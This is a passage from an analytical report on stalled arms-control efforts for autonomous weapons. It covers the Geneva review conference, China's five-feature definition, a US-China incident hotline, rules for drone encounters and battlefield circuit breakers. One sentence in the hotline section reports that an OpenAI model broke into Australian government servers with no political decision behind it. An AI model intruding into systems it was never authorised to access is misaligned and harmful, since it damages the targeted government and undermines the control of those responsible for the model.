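Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons finished a five-day review conference in Geneva. The convention restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries, and in 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiations or were open to them, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The table shows how the proposed mandate changed, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold favours a treaty but records the changes in detail.

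| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument |

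Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" even after the treaty's supporters had stopped insisting on a binding result. The Russian delegation said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, also attributes the collapse to Russian objections. The United States argued for voluntary norms and, in Løvold's account, helped weaken the text.

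Government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it is binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward" (Jurist). It is progress, because the experts now have a text to write, but Russia or the United States can still block it at the end.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could go ahead without the major military powers, as opponents of landmines did in 1997. Most of the world's governments joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty might make autonomous weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the countries most able to fight a hyperwar.

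### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it proposed dividing autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and listed five features of the unacceptable kind. Analysts generally take this to mean that a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable. The Russian Molniya drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia shows how little such a ban would cover.

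| Feature | Did the Molniya have it? |
|---|---|
| Enough explosive or other means to kill | Yes |
| No human control during the whole task | Arguably, though an operator seems to have chosen the place |
| No way to stop it once it starts | Apparently, because it had no antenna for receiving orders |
| Attacks regardless of conditions and targets | No, because it looked for objects it had been trained to recognise |
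| Learns by itself and exceeds human expectations | No sign of this |

Critics say the definition rules out almost no weapons, since no general would want one that attacks at random and cannot be switched off. The Molniya also fails China's test for an acceptable weapon, which requires that people be able to suspend the weapon at any time. It therefore falls between the two categories, and China has proposed no clear rule for such weapons.

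A narrow ban can still be worth having. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers left many other military lasers legal, which helped states agree to it. But that ban covered a weapon that armies could have used. China's proposal would let it support a treaty without giving up any weapon it is known to want. The American standard of "appropriate levels" of human judgment is about as easy to meet.

### Proposals for a hotline, safer encounters and circuit breakers

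The incident channel is the furthest along of the practical proposals. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". A call might have cleared up what was aboard the Chinese ship whose cargo a chatbot misidentified. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) gives another reason for guard rails, which is that an OpenAI model broke into Australian government servers without any political decision behind it. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Washington would want to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack.

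The country whose system went wrong would gain most from the call. The other country would gain information but would have to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had attacked on purpose might also claim an accident. The two could make test calls to check that the line works, as Washington and Moscow have done on theirs since the 1960s, but they could not check that each was reporting every incident. Either country might also refuse a call, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when Lloyd Austin tried to reach him after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In mid-November, public statements still did not cover who would staff the new channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

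A telephone call is of little use in a battle that lasts 30 seconds, so another proposal is to prevent such battles. In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement for autonomous craft that could include minimum distances and a ban on simulated attacks. It would resemble the rules that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1972 to stop their ships and aircraft from harassing each other, and the voluntary rules for encounters that Washington and Beijing adopted in 2014.

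The right distance depends on speed. Two drone boats approaching each other at 30 knots each close one nautical mile a minute, so a two-mile limit gives an officer two minutes to react. Two drone aircraft at 300 knots each would close the same distance in 12 seconds, and would need a 20-mile limit to give the officer as long. Both countries would gain from fewer accidents. China might object that many encounters happen near its coast, so making them safer would also make American surveillance safer. Compliance would be easy to check without reading a craft's code, because radar and cameras record where it goes.

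Limits near nuclear command are harder to check. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, said in a lecture in Beijing on 30 June that countries broadly agree on keeping AI out of nuclear command. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that he also suggested a moratorium on crossing dangerous technical thresholds, which scientists would define. China would gain more than the United States from a ban on using AI to hunt for nuclear launchers and submarines, since it has about 600 warheads and the United States has about 3,700. But software that finds a truck carrying an anti-ship missile can also find one carrying a nuclear missile, so inspectors could not tell which it was meant to find. A ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft would be easier to police, because inspectors could examine the craft.

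Scharre considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic and favours circuit breakers, though he told Rodriguez that he doesn't know how to put a speed limit on warfare. As a circuit breaker in the imagined battle at the reef, Blue could program its drones to stop firing and withdraw once it had lost at least five. Red's fire in the round ending at 12 seconds would raise Blue's losses from about three to about eight and trigger the withdrawal. Red would have lost about five by then. Whether the battle ended there would depend on Red's orders, which Blue does not know.

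A circuit breaker would most help whichever side was losing when it tripped, so a side that expected to win would have little reason to install one. No outsider could check the breaker before a battle. Publishing its threshold would reassure a cautious rival, but an aggressive one could then keep its attacks below that threshold, for example by destroying four drones at a time.

### Why neither side accepts stricter limits

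Fear can make a country abandon limits it has already accepted. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the landmine treaty. But fear should also make a limit attractive if it would restrain the feared rival too. Fear therefore explains why a government would refuse to disarm alone better than it explains why the United States resisted even negotiating a treaty that could cover everyone.

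Some evidence suggests that American officials expect to win. Bessent said that keeping the lead in AI was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne), although he was talking about cyberattacks. A country that expects to stay ahead has more to lose from limits. China's narrow definition may reflect a desire for time to catch up, or caution about giving up a technology before knowing what it can do.

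The difficulty of inspecting software best explains what the two countries have agreed on. Under New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. If inspectors read a drone's code, its owner could load different software after they left. A hotline needs no such inspection, and neither does the nuclear statement, because neither leader gains by cheating. Yet endorsing the text in A Coruña would not have required inspections either, so both governments also seem to want to avoid limiting what they can do later.

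The deadlock in Geneva is weak evidence of an arms race between the United States and China, since Russia did much of the blocking. Combat experience does not explain the deadlock well either, because Russia was already arguing that existing law was sufficient several years before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It does, however, now use weapons that a treaty might prohibit. A state may also refuse to give up the option of using such weapons without having a plan for hyperwar.

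Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft would help show which explanation is right, because each side could use equipment it already has to check compliance. If Washington and Beijing refused these rules too, the difficulty of inspecting software could not be the reason. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
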